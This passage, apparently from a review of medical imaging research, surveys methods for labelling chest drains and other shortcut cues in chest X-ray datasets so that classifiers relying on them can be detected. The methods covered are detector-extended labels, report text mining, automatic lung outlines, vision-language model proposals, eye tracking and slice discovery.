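Software can extend a small set of human labels to many more images, but its errors are harder to notice. NEATX covers only NIH patients with a collapsed lung, so Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on its labels and used it to find drains in the other patients. Pedersen and colleagues used labels made in a similar way, and those labels missed a drain in three of the five images they checked. A detector that performs well on patients with collapsed lungs may not perform well on patients with other conditions.

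Written reports can replace hand-labelling altogether. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), radiologists helped to list terms for chest drains, such as "pigtail catheter", and a program searched for them in the MIMIC-CXR reports. The researchers used the results to train a drain detector, which they then ran on NIH images. With the detector's labels, they closely reproduced Oakden-Rayner's finding that a network is worse at detecting collapsed lungs when there is no drain. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the labels are accurate, because the same gap in performance could appear even if many of them were wrong.

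Software can also mark regions. Colour rules take little effort, but they work only for objects with a distinctive colour, such as the patches in ISIC images. Programs that outline organs are more widely useful because they can exclude hospital markers and text outside the chest, but there may be little left for them to correct. Chapagai and colleagues outlined the lungs and heart automatically and found that an ordinary convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps already focused mainly on the chest for over 97% of the findings it flagged, although many of those findings were wrong.

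Vision-language models could propose labels or regions for a person to check. Sourget's and Pedersen's teams tested such models only as classifiers, so their results don't show how accurate the proposals would be. However, five of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested recognised collapsed lungs better when a drain was present. If a developer used these models' diagnoses as training labels, patients without drains would be more likely to be mislabelled, and the new network could learn the same cue. Asking a model only whether an image contains a drain would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to check a sample of its answers.

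Eye tracking can record where experts look as they read images. Parmar's team used such recordings to find that their outlines of collapsed lungs had been too tight. Some methods need no marks and instead search for groups of images that a network is likely to get wrong. In Saab's test, where drains were the misleading cue, these methods helped less than boxes did.
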